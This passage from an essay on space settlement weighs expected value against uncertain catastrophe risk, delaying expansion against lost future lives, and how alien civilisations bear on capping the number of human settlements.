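If q is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the expected number of surviving settlements keeps rising as more are added, and reaches about 500 with a thousand settlements. The 50% chance that all thousand survive outweighs the near-certain disaster if q is 2%. Somebody who cared only about expected value would therefore never stop expanding, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. I think this is a reason to distrust expected value alone, and also a reason to wait, because people who first found out the true value of q could expand freely if it was 0 and stay at home if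 it was 2%.

### Lost futures and other civilisations

The usual moral objection to limits is that they would prevent enormous numbers of good lives. The risk researcher Seth Baum points out in *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* (Nautilus, 2017) that collectors around the Sun could give humanity a billion times more energy than Earth can, and that the Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars. Stone has this loss in mind when he calls staying on Earth, or keeping to a few star systems, "not a serious option".

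People who think this way have little reason to oppose a delay. Bostrom's 2003 argument about "astronomical waste" counts the lives lost while space stays empty, yet he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of it, and a thousand-year delay would lose only a ten-thousandth as much. Baum, too, would leave the final decision to later generations, who will understand settlement better, and would work on keeping civilisation intact in the meantime.

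A permanent cap is much harder to defend on this view. If g can fall towards zero, the cap gives up nearly everything that humanity could have had, whereas it gives up almost nothing if g can never fall, because total value would level off anyway. Gottlieb describes views in population ethics on which it matters to make people happy but not to create more happy people. On those views, the people who would never exist lose nothing, though people alive now would still have reasons to want backups.

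Limits would also do less good if aliens exist, because nobody on Earth could limit alien settlements. If a thousand alien settlements within reach each had the same g as a human one, cutting the number of human settlements from a thousand to ten would only halve the total risk. With no aliens, the same cut would reduce the risk a hundredfold. Stone calls this one of the most uncomfortable implications of his argument. He thinks aliens could strengthen the case for expanding quickly, because a cautious civilisation might find that others had already decided how the galaxy was run. But people have found no sign of aliens, and expanding quickly to get ahead of them would certainly bring the risks of expansion forward, whether or not they exist.
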